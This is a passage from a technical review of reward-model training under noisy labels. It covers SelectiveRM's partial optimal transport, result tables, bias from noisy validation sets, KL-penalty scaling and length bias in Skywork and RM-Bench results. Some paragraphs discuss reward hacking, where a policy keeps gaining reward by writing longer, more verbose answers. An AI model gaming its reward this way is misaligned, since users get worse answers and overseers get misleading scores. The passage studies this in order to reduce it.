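Here z is the embedding, r_i the recorded label, r̂_j the predicted score and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. A match has a low transport cost if the two responses are similar and the label fits the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport would match every example, including those with wrong labels. Partial optimal transport matches only a share κ of the total weight, at the lowest transport cost, and leaves the rest unmatched. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

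Suppose five responses are nearly identical, four are labeled "good" and one "bad", and the network gives all five a score of 0.8. Matching a "good" label to any of these predictions gives a loss of about 0.22, while matching the "bad" label gives 1.61. The "bad" label would fit a low prediction better, but low predictions belong to dissimilar responses, so that match would increase the distance term. If κ is 0.8, the optimal plan leaves the "bad" label out.

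Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to good or bad labels and reversed 20% of them. The table gives errors on clean test labels. Forward correction is the usual name in classification for putting the error rate inside the likelihood.

| Method | HelpSteer, squared error | UltraFeedback, squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
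| Naive training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.273 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| Negative smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.236 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.074 |

Negative smoothing improved on naive training in every column, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' results at high noise. Most of SelectiveRM's advantage comes from discarding examples. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that discarded the highest-cost matches without considering similarity had a squared error of 0.062, close to the full method's 0.057.

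These errors depend on how far the predictions lie from 0 and 1, as well as on whether the model ranks responses correctly. With 20% of labels reversed, a naive model that recognised every good and bad response would still learn to predict 0.8 and 0.2. Its absolute error would be 0.2 and its squared error 0.04, although its ranking would be perfect. A method can therefore do well in the table just by moving predictions back towards 0 and 1.

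The task also differs from preference learning in its label balance. The reported errors and R² values for HelpSteer imply that only about 10% of the test responses have the rarer label. If the training data are similar, reversing 20% of all labels leaves 8% of responses correctly labeled as the rarer class and wrongly adds another 18%, so more than two-thirds of the responses with that label are mislabeled. Preference pairs avoid this problem because every pair has one winner and one loser.

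Pan and colleagues then trained policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the policies responded safely to attempts to provoke harmful answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the naive reward model with SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT, a test of toxic content. The HarmBench gain is small for a set of 2,000 prompts. Pan and colleagues did not include forward correction or negative smoothing in the policy comparison.

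### Choosing a model with noisy validation labels

Pan and colleagues also reversed labels in the validation set and kept only the test set clean. This is realistic, since developers seldom have clean labels to spare, but a noisy validation set can lead them to choose the wrong model.

Suppose 20% of the validation labels are flipped at random. One reward model gives the better response in every pair a probability of 98%, and another gives it 80%. Their average losses are 0.02 and 0.22 on clean labels, but 0.80 and 0.50 on the noisy ones. The second model looks better on the noisy labels because its probabilities match the noise rate. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss has the same bias, and works against any correction that restores the original reward gaps.

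Accuracy is safer when flips are random, but flipping 20% of the labels shrinks a lead of 2 points to 1.2, while the sampling error stays about the same. If the annotators share a mistake, accuracy can also favor the wrong model. Suppose they wrongly choose the longer response in 20% of pairs. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly then scores 80% on their labels, while one that has learned their habit scores 100%. A larger validation set makes it more likely that the second model is selected.

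One remedy is to use the most careful annotation for validation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model on labels from language models, but chose among its saved versions by accuracy on pairs that people had verified.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

When PPO has a KL penalty with coefficient η, the ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

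π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η),

where π_ref is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. Only the ratio r/η matters.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two responses and the true reward gap is 2. At η = 0.5, the ideal policy gives the better response 98% of the time. Smoothing at 0.1 reduces the learned gap to 1.42 and the share of better responses to 94%. Raising η to 0.7 without smoothing would give about the same share. Best-of-n sampling, in contrast, picks the same response as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

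Smoothing can therefore appear to prevent reward hacking because the policy moves less. Margins or a shared temperature above 1 can have the opposite effect, since both can enlarge the gaps. The PPO runs with soft and majority labels had this problem because they used the same penalty for reward models with different scales.

Comparing policies at the same KL divergence, instead of after the same number of steps, removes much of the confusion. Some remains because no single value of η can undo the uneven shrinkage that smoothing causes.

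Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their Fudan PPO runs all trained without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the ideal policy is the same at every reward scale, although the scale can still affect the size of the updates. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so a uniform change of scale mostly cancels out. With no penalty, only the limits on each update and the length of the run keep the policy near its starting point, so the baselines in these studies may have deteriorated sooner than they would in ordinary use.

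### Errors that favour long answers

Unlike random flips at a rate below one half, an error that consistently favours one kind of response can change which response wins.

Suppose a short response is better than a long one by a gap of 1, but annotators treat the extra length as worth 1.5. They choose the long response 62% of the time, and a reward model trained with the plain loss scores it 0.5 higher than the short one. Smoothing at 0.1 reduces this lead to 0.40, while using the unbiased loss instead, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1, increases it to 0.63. No smoothing rate below 0.5 puts the short response ahead. A policy trained on these scores can keep gaining reward by writing longer answers.

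Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in a policy trained with the plain reward model. As PPO continued, its responses improved only in complexity and verbosity, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence declined. When the policy was trained with SMORM-F, all five improved. The ratings came from SMORM's own second output layer, so ratings from a separate judge would be stronger evidence.

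RM-Bench tests the preference for detailed answers directly. In its easy pairs, the better response is also the more detailed one. In its normal pairs, both have the same style, and in its hard pairs the better response is the more concise. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Reward model | Training loss | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Weighted by preference strength | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
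| Skywork, 27B, 2024 data | Plain | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | Plain | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | Plain | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

INF drops by 26 points from the normal to the hard pairs, even with training weights of 1, 3 and 10. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model, trained with the plain loss on much larger and more carefully checked data, drops by only 8.5 points. The 1-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, drops by 22 points, so model size matters as well.

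SelectiveRM would also perform poorly with such an error. If annotators overrate most long answers, similar examples carry the same mistake, so a wrong label is easy to match. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Afsharrad and colleagues' noise test doesn't show how methods handle such an error either, because it shifted ratings in random directions.

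### Losses in current recipes

Most recent recipes use the plain loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for preference pairs, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) also trains with it, using language models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

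NVIDIA got its best HelpSteer2 results by weighting pairs, but later used the plain loss to train the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). It also tried longer training, but one pass over the data worked best. Researchers still use margins, weights and smoothing as baselines, for example in Xie and colleagues' experiments on Unified-Feedback.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest published test of alternatives in *Skywork-Reward*, training a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with each of eight losses on the same 80,000 pairs.

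| Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Plain | 93.8 |
| Shared temperature | 93.7 |
| Focal weighting | 93.6 |
| Focal weighting with a penalty on near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge loss, which stops at a fixed gap | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared distance from a fixed gap | 92.3 |
| Separate cross-entropy for each response | 87.6 |

The researchers conclude that the plain loss is the best overall, but the top five scores are within half a point of one another, which is about the sampling error. A shared temperature should make little difference in any case. The only large drop comes from judging each response separately, which trains the model to rate every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, even when both are good. The table does not include label smoothing or a margin inside the logistic function.

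Changing the data had a much larger effect. The same Gemma model scored 88.1 after training with the plain loss on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 5.7 points below its score with Skywork's 80,000. Skywork's researchers later inspected those pairs and filtered them with several language models, and training on the remaining 66,000 gave a score of 96.3. They say it is unclear whether such high scores mean better rewards for policy training or overfitting to RewardBench. Some of the original training prompts overlapped with the test, but removing most of the overlapping prompts raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3.

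Skywork trained its 2025 models with only the plain loss and concentrated on the labels. Its researchers compared published variants of their earlier Gemma model on seven benchmarks, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original. They limit this conclusion to that family of models. The variants came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

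Skywork's checking process kept about 26 million of 40 million pairs. It compared the recorded preferences with those of a reward model trained on human-verified labels, and used language models or a second reward model as a further check. In an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, but adding checked pairs did. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and putting them back helped further, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Wang and colleagues flipped labels using reward models trained on the disputed labels themselves, while Skywork had a separate source of human judgement.

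The quality of that judgement also mattered. In a smaller experiment, the starting reward model averaged 71.0. The average rose to 71.4 after checking by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult language models. Such tools can catch errors that many annotators share, including broken links.
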